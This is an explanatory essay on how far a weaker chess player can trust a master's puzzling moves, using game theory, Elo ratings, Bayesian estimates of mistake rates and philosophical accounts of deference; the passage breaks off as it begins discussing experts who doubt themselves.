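# Deferring to a stronger player's unexplained moves: what a weaker player can and cannot verify

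## What does it mean to defer to a move you do not understand?

Deference means letting another person's judgement replace or outweigh one's own on a question. Patients defer to surgeons and passengers to pilots, usually without the knowledge to check the expert's work, and often without ever learning whether they were right to trust. Deference is easier to judge in chess and in Go, the East Asian game of surrounding territory with stones, because each game ends with a result and ratings give a fair idea of who is stronger. For chess positions with only a few pieces left, computed tables called endgame tablebases give the exact result under perfect play. Players can therefore sometimes find out afterwards whether a strange-looking move was right.

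A club player is facing a master at a weekend tournament. On move fourteen, the master pushes a pawn to a square where the club player can take it without being recaptured. The capture exposes no piece and allows no check, and after five minutes the club player still cannot find what the master gets in return. The master may have seen further, or may have lost the pawn by mistake. The club player has to judge whether the move is sound, and he also has to choose a reply while his clock is running.

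### What makes a move a mistake

There is a definite answer to whether the master has made a mistake, even if nobody alive knows it. Chess involves no luck once the players have drawn colours, and each player knows every move so far. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, concluded from these two features that in every position White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw.

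This result is usually called Zermelo's theorem, after a 1913 paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, showed that he was more interested in how many moves a win might take. László Kalmár clearly stated the three-way division about fifteen years later. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, extended it to every two-player game with alternating moves, complete information and a finite number of stages. This includes Go, provided the rules prevent endless games.

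The value of a position is the result (win, draw or loss) that follows if both sides play perfectly from there. A move is a mistake if it worsens that value for the player who makes it, and sound otherwise. A blunder is a serious mistake. A refutation is a reply and follow-up that show a move to be a mistake. So far, the pawn push on move fourteen is only an apparent mistake, meaning that it looks like a mistake to the weaker player and may or may not be one.

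Under these definitions, no move can raise the value of a position for the player who makes it, because the value already assumes the best move. Even a brilliant sacrifice can at most preserve that value. In a lost position, every legal move is sound, including one that gives away the queen, because the value cannot fall any further.

In some games, a short calculation shows which player can force a win. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can write the pile sizes in binary and check whether each column holds an even number of ones. Nobody has such a rule for chess, and searching every line of play from the opening is infeasible. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about thirty legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves and 10^120 lines of play over a forty-move game. A machine checking one line every microsecond would need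 more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

The master therefore does not know the value either. Both players estimate it as Shannon described. They follow particular lines until the position calms down, then judge the resulting position by its pieces, pawns, king safety and other features. His rough scale gives the queen nine points, the rook five, the bishop and knight three each, and the pawn one. Such rules have only "a kind of statistical validity", and they mislead badly in the middle of a sequence. For example, after White's queen takes Black's, White is a queen ahead by this count, but only until Black recaptures on the next move.

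This leaves the club player two ways to be wrong about the pawn. He may have stopped calculating before the moves that win it back or win something bigger. Or he may have looked far enough ahead but misjudged the final position, counting his extra pawn and missing how badly his pieces stand.

The master has no facts about the position that are hidden from the club player, because both are looking at the same board. In contrast, a surgeon may have seen a scan that the patient has not, and a card player holds cards that the others cannot see. The master may have studied the opening at home, but that study is still calculation and judgement, which the club player could in principle reproduce from the position in front of him, though he is not good enough to do so.

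### What a rating predicts

"Stronger" means here that the master would win most games between the two. Elo ratings put a number on it. They are numbers fitted to game results, such that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. The prediction takes the form of an expected score, the average points per game a player should get when a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives Arpad Elo's formula, which amounts to

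expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the opponent's rating minus one's own. With equal ratings the gap is zero and the expected score is one half. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as the article *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* puts it.

The formula can also convert a claimed score into the rating it implies. In Yudkowsky's (2025) short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a complacent club player named Humman rates his chances against a visiting International Master at "forty-sixty". The master's title implies a rating of about 2400. Setting the expected score to 0.4 gives 10^(gap/400) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.5, or about 70 points. Humman's estimate therefore implies that he is rated about 2330, far above the level expected of a small-town amateur. The official conversion table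 of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives a gap of 72 points, a negligible difference.

An expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. In the games that Milvang collected, a White player rated 2500 facing a Black player rated 2300 won 69.3%, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%, for an average score of 0.78. The formula gives 0.76 for a 200-point lead, and White's advantage of moving first would account for the small difference. Milvang had found years earlier that real results strayed from the official table, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed its ratings to bring the two back into line.

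Suppose the club player at the weekend tournament is rated 1800 and the master 2400. The rating formula gives the club player an expected score of 0.03, though its predictions are less reliable at gaps this wide. That figure is based on the results of whole games, so it doesn't measure how good move fourteen is.

### The move, the winner and the reason

The club player could trust that the move is sound, that the master will win, or, if the master later explains the move, that the explanation is correct. People easily confuse these, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

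A weaker player can most easily be confident about who will win. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, writes that he would predict the same next move for Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, as for a lesser grandmaster, because in either case he can only guess the best move using his own weak chess. His belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction about how the game will end. That belief also depends on knowing what Kasparov wants. The International Master in the *Tale* mostly defends and leaves Humman's many weaknesses alone so that the game will last long enough to teach Humman something. An observer who assumed that every move was an attempt to win as fast as possible would misread many of them.

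A master can win after a mistake because the club player misses the refutation, and this must happen often between players 600 points apart. A master can also play a sound move on move fourteen and lose after a blunder on move thirty. So the result of the game does not prove whether the pawn push was sound.

A thought experiment from the comments under Yudkowsky's story shows an even sharper difference between soundness and strength. Two programs never make a move that lowers the value of the position, so neither ever makes a mistake in the strict sense. From the remaining moves, one program always picks the move that a strong chess engine (a computer program that plays and evaluates positions) rates highest, and the other always picks the one it rates lowest. The second program would give away a bishop whenever the position would still be a draw afterwards. The commenter who started the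 discussion suspected that a similarly unambitious program might never reach a rating of 1000. Much of practical strength lies in setting problems that the opponent is likely to get wrong, and a position's value as a win, draw or loss does not measure that.

Another commenter went further and asked why there should be any fact about which move is better, if a move can be good against one style of player and bad against another. The theorem shows that soundness, at least, does not depend on the opponent. A move that turns a won position into a drawn one is a mistake against everybody, because a reply exists that holds the draw. But the objection has some force for the pawn sacrifice on move fourteen. The master may have known that the sacrifice was dubious and judged that an 1800 player would not cope with it, in which case it was both a mistake and a sensible bet.

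A stronger player's skill gives his moves some authority, but his remarks about them carry only part of it. Suppose the club player asks after the game why the master gave up the pawn, and the master answers that he wanted the open file. The club player can question both whether that was the master's reason and whether the file was worth a pawn. The master may have moved on feel and found the reason afterwards, or reduced twenty minutes of calculation to a phrase an amateur can follow. In either case, the move could be sound and the reason worthless. The master may also have given his reason honestly and been wrong about the file's value. Politeness can also affect what a master says. When Humman fishes for a compliment, the International Master searches his memory of the game, gives up, and praises him for not throwing pieces away on the very next move. The praise is true enough, but the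 master chose it to get out of an awkward conversation.

### Opponent, pupil, spectator

What deference asks of the weaker player depends on where he sits.

For the opponent, deferring means lowering the estimate of his own position. One side's gain in chess is the other's loss, so if the master probably has something for the pawn, the club player's extra pawn is probably not a clear advantage. He thought he was comfortably better, and should now think he is only a little better, level, or worse. Humman never makes this adjustment, even after losing. He takes the master's early castling and broken pawn wall for a mistake, thinks the game is undecided until he loses his last rook near the end, and afterwards congratulates the master on defending the resulting weaknesses so well.

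Lowering the estimate does not mean copying the master's ideas or doing what the master seems to want, and it does not tell the club player whether to take the pawn. A sound sacrifice is one that does not lower the value of the master's position. If the position was a draw before the push, it is still a draw afterward, so some reply holds the draw, and that reply may well be the capture. Amateurs often decline a strong player's sacrifice out of respect, assuming it must be a trap, but they need separate evidence that accepting it loses.

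When a coach points to the same pawn push in a pupil's own game and says to play it, deferring does mean making the move, and presumably both want the pupil to win. But the value of a position assumes perfect play by both sides, and the pupil has to play the next twenty moves. Shannon noted that a position can be easy to win with an extra queen and very difficult to win with an extra pawn, though a perfect player would see no difference between the two. A sacrifice that the coach could follow up with a forced win may just lose the pupil a pawn. The pupil can therefore fully accept the coach's verdict on the move and still do better by playing a duller one.

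A spectator doesn't have to choose a move, so he can believe what he likes about the pawn, change his mind often, and wait for the result or an engine's analysis. He is therefore the best placed to keep an open mind, but also the most likely to hold an opinion that has never had consequences for him.

### Believing one thing and playing another

Humman's refusal to bet on himself shows that a person may not fully believe the probability he states. He puts his chances of winning at 40% and won't bet because he will probably lose. That is a good reason to refuse an even bet. But he also refuses three-to-one odds, at which a $100 bet would earn him $60 on average if the 40% were right, saying that he is a chess player and not a gambler. That may be true, but he would also act this way if he did not believe his own estimate.

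The club player should look for a refutation even if he believes the master's push is sound. Suppose he is 90% sure that it is, and his expected score is 0.03. Suppose also that if a refutation exists, he has a one-in-five chance of finding it in ten minutes, and that finding it would bring him to an even game, with an expected score of 0.5. Ten minutes of looking then has a 2% chance (one tenth times one fifth) of success, so it raises his expected score by a little over 0.009 of a point. That is nearly a third of the score he could otherwise expect. These figures are invented, but they would have to be very different to change the conclusion.

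Examining a move takes some time, but not much. When one of the players has a rating of 2400 or more, FIDE requires at least 120 minutes for each player, assuming a sixty-move game, which is two minutes a move. If the club player spends ten minutes on the pawn push, he uses a twelfth of his time. He can do that for the occasional move that looks plainly wrong, but if he spent ten minutes on every one of the master's moves, he would run out of time on move twelve, before the pawn push.

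Conversely, the club player may decide after ten minutes that the pawn is more likely free than poisoned, and still leave it alone. Taking it may win a little if he is right but get him mated if he is wrong, while a quiet reply keeps the game level. In that case, a modest chance that the master has seen something is enough to make the quiet reply correct.

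## What does a surprising move by a stronger player tell you?

The club player cannot tell from the board whether the master's pawn push is sound, but he can consider how often players of that strength make mistakes and how often their sound moves look wrong to an amateur. From these two rates he can work out how much weight to give his own surprise.

### Knowing the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explains that the stronger he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he assigns to Kasparov winning rather than drawing or losing. That forecast can turn out wrong, so his belief is testable even though it doesn't help him guess Kasparov's next move.

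He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turn at any junction, but he is confident of reaching the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and took different roads. His confidence depends on the friend wanting him to catch the flight, planning well enough, and knowing the city. If the friend wanted him to miss the flight, the turns would be just as unpredictable, but the car would end up somewhere else.

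One commenter objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off all the bumpers, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader replied that people do predict the pinball from its path, but so quickly that they don't notice. They know that the ball tends to move down from almost any point it can reach, so they expect it to continue until it can't go any lower. If someone blocked the hole, they could use the same reasoning to predict that the ball would end up somewhere else. A further reply described a simpler machine, in which the ball runs through tubes and falls left or right at random at each fork. The odds at every fork would be enough to work out where the ball ends up, but the odds on each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict his game, because the observer also has to know that he is trying to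 win.

If the master's pawn push is sound, he is accepting a visible loss now for a later gain that the club player cannot see yet. An observer who assumed that he never makes such trades would mistake every sacrifice for an error.

Another commenter gave the example of a thermostat. If he sets it to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He concluded that it isn't strange to know a result without knowing the actions that produce it. Every control system works this way, because it selects each action for its effect on the result.

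Another reader answered that this was Yudkowsky's own point, and the two positions are close. But the thermostat example shows that a predictable result doesn't prove great intelligence. This hardly matters to the club player, who only needs the master to win chess games reliably. The commenter also explained that confidence in a thermostat comes from engineers knowing exactly what determines its actions, while people expect Kasparov to beat ordinary masters because he has done it so often, though almost nobody knows how he chooses his moves.

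### Vinge's principle

A stronger player's moves are hard to predict. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI, states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones where perfect play is out of reach. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, would move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by copying it.

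Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how an observer becomes less sure of a player's next move, but more sure of the final result, as the player gets stronger. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

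A reader objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by running its program by hand on paper, but conceded that this would take too long to be feasible. In any case, the principle is about predicting moves without a machine's help, and someone working through the program line by line is only doing the machine's job slowly. A club player at the board has only his own judgement to predict with.

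The weaker player can still predict many of the master's moves, such as plain recaptures and escapes from check, because both players see them at once. The principle stops applying when a game is simple enough for the weaker player to know the best play already. In Nim, a player who knows the binary rule can work out every winning move, and no opponent can find a better one.

If the master always played the move the club player had in mind, he would be no stronger than the club player. The club player should therefore expect some surprises. But a beginner would surprise him too. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post *Expected Creative Surprises* made this point about an opponent who picks moves at random. Such an opponent is unpredictable, but the sillier the moves get, the more certain you become of winning.

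### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital separates these two kinds of surprise with a thought experiment. Suppose the club player is playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves he writes down a probability for every legal move. A program called RandomBlue then picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. If he gives a strange pawn push 5%, RandomBlue plays it one time in twenty. His forecast for any single move is therefore the same for both programs.

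These probabilities can be well calibrated without showing any understanding of chess. Calibration means that moves he gives a 5% chance are played about 5% of the time. With twenty legal moves, he could give each one 5%, and RandomBlue would then choose moves without regard to how good they are.

The weaker player should still expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. Suppose one in twenty of RandomBlue's moves is a losing blunder. Over forty moves, the chance of at least one such blunder is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. He cannot see this difference in his move-by-move forecasts because he cannot calculate where the moves lead. With unlimited computing power, he could follow every line to its end and see the difference.

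In an earlier version of the experiment in *Expected Creative Surprises*, a computer chose its moves at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky assigned to Kasparov's possible moves. He said it might open by pushing the king's knight's pawn two squares, which the real Kasparov would never do. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky should then give that move a probability of zero, so the computer would never play it either. That is right if Yudkowsky is certain Kasparov would never play it, but if he doesn't know what Kasparov might play, he has to give bad moves a small probability, and the computer will occasionally play one. The commenter accepted that his objection did not cover this case.

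Suppose each program plays the pawn push that the club player gave a 5% chance. If RandomBlue plays it, he should expect to win sooner than before, because the program happened to pick a move he had reason to think poor. But he should expect to do worse than before if Deep Blue plays it.

The updates differ because Deep Blue estimates its chance of winning after each move and plays the move with the highest estimate. When it pushes the pawn, the club player learns that it gave the push a higher estimate than any other move. RandomBlue's random choice reflects only the club player's own ranking, plus some luck.

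Suppose he had put Deep Blue's winning chances at 60% after a natural recapture and 40% after the push. Once Deep Blue pushes, he has to raise the 40%, lower the 60%, or do both. According to Arbital, he would mostly raise the estimate for the push, because an unlikely move has to be better than every alternative. He is more likely to have underrated one move than to have overrated all the others.

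That does not always hold, because the recapture and every other quiet move might fail to the same threat, one he has not noticed. Deep Blue would then be giving up the pawn because its position is in trouble, and the surprising move would be a sign that its opponent is doing well. So a strange move is most impressive when the player passed over several good ordinary moves to make it. In a position that already looked lost, a wild queen sacrifice may just be the best remaining chance.

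### The chance that the move is a mistake

Deep Blue's ranking earns a lot of trust in this example because the example takes its strength for granted. A human master sometimes ranks his options wrongly. Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, can take this into account. Call the master's mistake rate q, the chance that one of his mistakes looks wrong to the club player b, and the chance that one of his sound moves looks wrong to him a. Then

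P(mistake | looks wrong) = qb / (qb + (1 − q)a).

Suppose, for illustration, that the master makes a mistake on 2% of his moves (q = 0.02), and that half of his mistakes (b = 0.5) and a tenth of his sound moves (a = 0.1) look wrong to the club player. In a thousand moves, the master makes 20 mistakes, of which 10 look wrong, and 980 sound moves, of which 98 look wrong. Only 10 of the 108 moves that look wrong are mistakes, or about 9%. So it is reasonable for a club player to be 90% sure that the pawn push is sound.

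A mistake is five times as likely as a sound move to look wrong to the club player, so his suspicion raises the chance of a mistake from 2% to 9%. But the master makes so many more sound moves than mistakes that most of the ones that look wrong to the club player are sound. If another amateur with a mistake rate of 30% played the same push, the chance of a mistake would be 68%, and the club player would be right to take the pawn.

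A mistake is much more likely if the weaker player can see a concrete refutation, because he should find a specific reply that seems to win far less often after a sound move. With b = 0.95 and a = 0.002, the chance of a mistake is about 91%. In a thousand moves, he would see a refutation after 19 mistakes and wrongly think he saw one after about 2 sound moves.

The result of this second calculation depends mostly on the very small value of a. It assumes that he imagines a refutation for only one in five hundred sound moves, and many amateurs would overestimate themselves by claiming that rate. If he does so for one in fifty, the chance that the master has made a mistake falls from 91% to 49%. The value of b matters less. If he would spot only a fifth of the master's mistakes but a stayed at one in five hundred, seeing a refutation would still make a mistake 67% likely.

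So far the club player has known how strong his opponent is. Suppose instead that he has only heard that his opponent is a master. He thinks there is a 90% chance that this is true, in which case q is 0.02, and a 10% chance that his opponent is a much weaker player whose q is 0.3. In both cases b = 0.5 and a = 0.1.

Among a thousand such opponents, each playing one move, the 900 masters play about 97 moves that look wrong, of which 9 are mistakes. The 100 weaker players play 22 that look wrong, of which 15 are mistakes. Together, about 119 moves look wrong and 24 of those are mistakes, so the chance of a mistake rises to about 20%. Only 97 of the 119 came from masters, so his confidence that he is facing a master falls from 90% to about 82%.

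A small doubt about the opponent's strength has more than doubled the chance of a mistake, to 20%, and most of that comes from the possibility that he is not a master. The 30% mistake rate assumed for a weaker player is harsh. At 10%, the chance of a mistake would be about 13%, and the probability that the opponent is a master would fall only to about 87%.

### How often players make mistakes

Measuring real mistake rates requires positions whose true value is known. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) took every position with at most six pieces from two large collections of games and used endgame tablebases for the true values. About 200 million of the games came from the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play online, and about a million came from international tournaments between the world's strongest players.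 They excluded lost positions, where no mistake is possible, which left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players. They called any move that worsened the value of the position a blunder, so the term covers what the club player would call mistakes of any size.

For each position they counted the legal moves and worked out what share of them were mistakes. They called this share the blunder potential. It is also the chance that a player would go wrong by choosing a move blindfold. They then fitted a simple model in which a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given mistake. If β is the blunder potential, the model predicts a mistake rate of

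β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best-fitting c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. The table shows the mistake rates these values imply. The last column gives the result of Bayes' rule using the tournament players' rate, with b = 0.5 and a = 0.1.

| Share of legal moves that are mistakes | Amateurs' mistake rate | Tournament players' mistake rate | Chance that a tournament player's suspicious move is a mistake |
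|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 90% | 38% | 8.3% | 31% |

The rates come from the fitted curve, not direct counts, and they describe endgames. The amateurs also had only three minutes each for the whole game, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in skill. Even so, the tournament players' rate is more than thirty times as high in the hardest row as in the easiest. A master's "mistake rate" is an average over positions where he almost never errs and positions where he errs about one time in twelve.

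Mistake rates fell smoothly as ratings rose, though the curve flattened among the strongest players. But Anderson and colleagues found that a position's difficulty, measured by the share of legal moves that were mistakes, had a larger effect. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, increasing that share by 20 percentage points raised the mistake rate more than a 600-point rating advantage lowered it. Players rated 2700 made mistakes more often when 90% of the legal moves were wrong than players rated 1200 did when 30% were wrong.

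In a few common endgames, stronger players even made more mistakes than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so these mistakes were not traps. Nobody would have predicted this pattern from the ratings, and the paper does not explain it.

The researchers also tested how well a program could tell mistakes from sound moves in a set with equal numbers of each, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time using only the difficulty of the position, 55% using only the players' ratings, and 53% using only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve its accuracy. But the player's rating alone gave 62% accuracy when the researchers compared decisions in exactly the same position, so skill still mattered.

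An 1800 player almost always beats a 1200 player, even though ratings predict single mistakes badly, because small differences add up over a game. Suppose each player faces forty decisions from the middle row of the table. The tournament player has about a 33% chance of making at least one mistake, and the amateur about a 92% chance. The club player can therefore use a rating to predict the result fairly well, but not to judge with much confidence whether move fourteen is a mistake.

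The weaker player can also learn a little from the clock. In the three-minute games, mistakes became much more common in the last few seconds, but extra time made little difference when more than about ten seconds remained. Players who spent longer on a move were more likely to get it wrong, even in the same position, presumably because they were unsure what to do. A long think before a strange move is therefore a slightly worse sign than it seems, though this pattern among amateurs in three-minute games may not apply to a master with two hours.

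Tablebases do not cover the crowded position on move fourteen, so studies of whole games have to rely on an engine's evaluations. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) labels a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, as estimated from Stockfish's evaluations and the results of past games. This standard applies to every phase of the game, but it can differ from a tablebase's verdict because a move can make a drawn position much harder to hold while leaving it a draw, and because the engine can be wrong.

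In another engine-based comparison, *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024), elite players chose the engine's top-ranked move more often than low-rated players did. Both groups also did better in positions where more depended on the choice. This gives the weaker player a little more reason to trust the master if the pawn push was clearly the turning point of the game.

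The newest figures come from *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* by Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026). They used the engine KataGo to check 200 games by professionals and 200 games between other engines, and counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points compared with KataGo's best move. The professionals made errors on 5% of their moves and the engines on 21%.

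The engines did so badly because the count was based on the wrong goal. An engine plays to win by any margin, so once it is safely ahead it will give up a few points to avoid complications. Engines also play on in hopeless positions where a professional would resign, and their desperate invasions lose more points. When the researchers counted only the part of each game in which both sides still had at least a 10% chance of winning, the professionals' error rate was 4.4% and the engines' was 2.1%. As in the airport driver example, an observer who is wrong about a player's goal can mistake hundreds of good moves for errors.

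The professionals' error rate also rose during those contested games, from almost zero in the first forty moves to roughly 5 to 10% in the middle of the game. It approached 15% late on, perhaps because they were tired or short of time. Cerioli and colleagues caution that KataGo may favour engines built like itself. A move that loses three points also may not change who wins, so some of these errors are not strictly mistakes.

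The 2% used for the master is therefore only a reasonable order of magnitude for a strong player. The club player would do better to consider the kind of position. The master has probably not gone wrong if nearly every natural move holds the balance, but he may well have if there is only one good move and it is hard to find. In positions of the second kind, the good move is also more likely to look strange to an amateur. This raises a as well as q, so suspicion should grow less than the last column of the table shows.

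### When every odd move looks deep

A club player can easily misuse all this by raising his opinion of a master after every move. If the move is natural, he thinks that a strong player would of course find it, and if it is strange, he thinks that only a very strong player would dare to play it. Kasparov may have made a version of this mistake against Deep Blue in 1997.

Strange-looking and ordinary-looking moves can't both raise the club player's confidence that his opponent is strong. With the earlier figures for the possible master, a strange-looking move lowers that confidence from 90% to 82%, and an ordinary-looking one raises it to about 91%. Weighted by how often each happens, these average exactly 90%. They must, because if the club player knew his confidence would rise whatever came next, he should already be more confident. If no move could lower his confidence, none could raise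 it either, and he would learn nothing about the possible master's strength by watching him play.

Deep Blue seemed to be an exception only because the thought experiment fixed its strength in advance. When an opponent's strength is uncertain, the same odd move makes it a little less likely that he is as strong as people say. But if he is that strong, he has probably seen something the weaker player has missed. With these figures, it takes five or six ordinary-looking moves to offset one strange one. Three strange moves in a row would lower the probability that he is a master to about 52%, if each were independent of the others.

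Assuming that every move is sound can look like good judgement. If the master makes a mistake on 2% of moves, someone who assumes this will be right 98% of the time but will never catch a mistake. *Otter* (2026), a program that predicts human chess moves, has a milder form of this problem. It learned from human games in which serious errors are rare, so it tends to predict a sensible move even when the player is about to blunder.

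The club player can use results to get out of the circle, because he can recognise checkmate even if he doesn't understand the moves that led to it. Suppose his confidence that his opponent is a master has fallen to 82% after the pawn push, and that a master would beat him 97% of the time and the weaker player half the time, leaving draws aside. If he then loses, his confidence should rise to about 90%, and if he wins, it should fall to about 21%. A loss teaches him less than a win would because he had at least an even chance of losing to either player.

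The club player can find out whether the man is a master faster from the results of more games than from further study of the pawn move. Even someone who initially gave the man a 10% chance of being a master should be about 75% sure after he wins five straight games against players of the club player's strength, and almost 99% sure after ten. These figures assume that the observer knows who the opponents were and that the games were genuine.

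The positions themselves can distort results slightly. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rated as level and that players had reached millions of times online. After adjusting for the players' ratings, some positions still favoured White and others Black, and they tended to favour the same side in separate groups of accounts. The position itself may not be the cause, because players who choose a line may know it better. The typical effect was about two percentage points of White's score, whereas a 200-point rating advantage is worth about 26 percentage points. An easier position is therefore a poor explanation for a long run of wins.

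## Should your own reading of the position still count?

The club player could use Bayes' rule to combine the master's mistake rate with his own suspicion only because he had some idea how often his suspicions are right. Philosophers ask more generally how a person should revise his opinion once he learns what an expert thinks. Some say he should adopt the expert's view outright, and others say he should weigh it against his own.

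One position shows where their answers differ. Twenty moves after the pawn push, each side has only a king, a rook and some pawns. The master's king is on g8, at the edge of the board, behind unmoved pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and his rook on d8 guards the back row. He now moves the rook to d2, where it attacks the club player's pawns, but he has overlooked a mate in one. The club player sees that moving his own rook from e1 to e8 gives checkmate, because the king has no square to go to and no piece can capture the rook or block the check.

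### Matching the expert's confidence

The simplest rule tells a person to match the expert. If he learns that the expert gives a claim H the probability x, his own credence in H (his degree of confidence, written as a probability) should be x too:

P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x.

The logician Haim Gaifman discussed a rule of this form in 1988, and *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) includes it in a family of "Reflection" principles.

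The master would hardly have moved his rook unless he was almost sure it was safe. If his probability was 99.9%, a club player who followed the rule would also be 99.9% sure the move was safe, even after seeing that it allowed mate. The rule fails here because it relies only on the expert's opinion. It works when the weaker player knows nothing relevant that the expert has missed.

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished experts who know more from experts who reason better about shared evidence. A weather forecaster with satellite data knows more than her listeners, whereas the master reasons better about a board that he and the club player can both see. With an expert who reasons better, it makes sense to ask what he would conclude if he also knew whatever the club player has noticed.

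A person who defers completely to an adviser's judgement, but has evidence she lacks, should believe what he expects she would believe if she had that evidence too. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls such an adviser a guru. If X is the extra evidence and P′ is the adviser's probability function, the person's credence in H should be P′(H | X), her probability for H given X.

The club player can ask himself whether hearing his intended reply would change the master's mind. This test gives the right answer about the rook. If the club player said "rook to e8", the master would see the mate at once and agree that he had blundered. On move fourteen, saying "I can take that pawn" would have changed nothing, because the master had surely noticed that already.

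Strictly speaking, "rook to e8 is mate" is not extra evidence, because it follows from the rules and the position, which both players know. Under probability theory, a perfectly rational person is certain of everything that follows from what he knows. No chess player meets that standard, so the guru rule is useful in chess only if noticing a move counts as learning something.

Elga also holds that a person should give the conclusions of advisers he regards as his equals the same weight as his own. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes the more general rule behind this, which is that a person's probability for a disputed claim should equal the conditional probability he gave it before he thought the claim through and heard the other view. He has to imagine the disagreement in advance and ask who would probably be right.

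Before the game, the club player would have said that the master would probably be right if they disagreed about whether a pawn was free, but that he himself would probably be right about a mate in one he had checked. Suppose that masters overlook a mate in one on one move in 2,000, that he spots 95% of the mates they miss, and that at first glance he imagines a mate that isn't there on one move in 1,000. In 200,000 moves, he would see 95 real mates and about 200 imaginary ones, so only about a third of the mates he saw at first glance would be real. If checking every escape square cut his false alarms to one in 100,000 moves, about 98% of the mates he still believed in would be real. These rates are invented, but they show why he should check the mate before deciding how much to trust himself.

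### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, writing mainly about laws and commands, gave authority a stronger role. On his account, an authority's instruction replaces the reasons the authority was supposed to consider, so a person should not weigh the instruction alongside those reasons. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea, called preemption, from action to belief. In her view, if someone is an authority for me on a question, the fact that they believe an answer replaces my own reasons for or against it.

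The main argument for preemption is that reopening an expert's decisions usually makes a person's record worse. With the rates used earlier for move fourteen, a club player who trusts every one of 10,000 moves by the master judges 9,800 of them correctly. If he relies on his own judgment instead, he gets only 8,920 right, because he catches 100 mistakes but wrongly rejects 980 sound moves. Siding with himself in a random half of the disagreements would bring him to about 9,360, which is still worse than leaving his own opinion out altogether.

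But suppose he overrules the master only when he has checked a mate in one. At the rates above, the master overlooks about five of these in 10,000 moves. The club player would catch nearly all of them and raise a false alarm about once in 100,000 moves, so his total would rise to nearly 9,805. The gain is tiny, but each mate he catches wins him a game.

On a strict reading of preemption, the club player would have to give up those wins. The master was supposed to consider every reply when he moved his rook, including rook to e8. His judgement that the move was safe would therefore replace the club player's reason for thinking it a blunder, and the club player would look for another move.

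Jennifer Lackey objects more generally that someone who has set aside all his own reasons has no way to recognise when an authority has said something outrageous. She prefers to treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with the other evidence. Christoph Jäger adds that a person may have good reasons of his own for believing what the authority believes, and gains nothing by discarding them. He also thinks that a good authority should help people understand a subject. A pupil who replaced all his reasons with his coach's verdicts might play better moves in the short term but learn very little.

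Defenders of preemption can answer that it was never meant to cover such cases. Raz separated clear mistakes from great ones with the example of a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is plainly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. Another total may be off by thousands without anyone noticing until they add the numbers again. An overlooked mate in one is both clear and great, while a bad pawn sacrifice may lose the game without an amateur recognizing it as a mistake. Defenders can also say that the master is an authority only where he is more reliable than the club player. Once someone has pointed to the rook, he is hardly better at telling whether the king can escape.

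Both answers allow the club player to give checkmate. But he has to use his own reading of the position to decide which mistakes are clear and on which questions the master is more reliable, so preemption limited in this way still lets his reading count.

Weighing can count the same reason twice. On move fourteen, the club player doubted the push because he could take the pawn and saw nothing wrong with doing so. The master also saw that the pawn could be taken, and pushed it anyway. He had already taken that reason into account, so it should carry very little extra weight. If the club player gave such reasons full weight every time, he would fall back towards the 8,920 correct judgements he makes on his own. On ordinary moves, careful weighing and preemption therefore lead to nearly the same judgement.

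When a master's rook move seems to allow mate in one, a club player's own reading should still count, because nothing can compensate for being mated. A master may knowingly give up a pawn for an open file, but no master who is trying to win or draw knowingly allows a mate in one that he could avoid. So either the master missed the mate or the club player misread the board, and the club player can find out which by checking the squares around the king.

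### When the expert doubts himself

So far, the expert has trusted his own judgement. Dorst and colleagues consider "modest" experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones worth deferring to. The rule of matching the expert's probability runs into problems when the expert is modest, even when nobody has overlooked anything.

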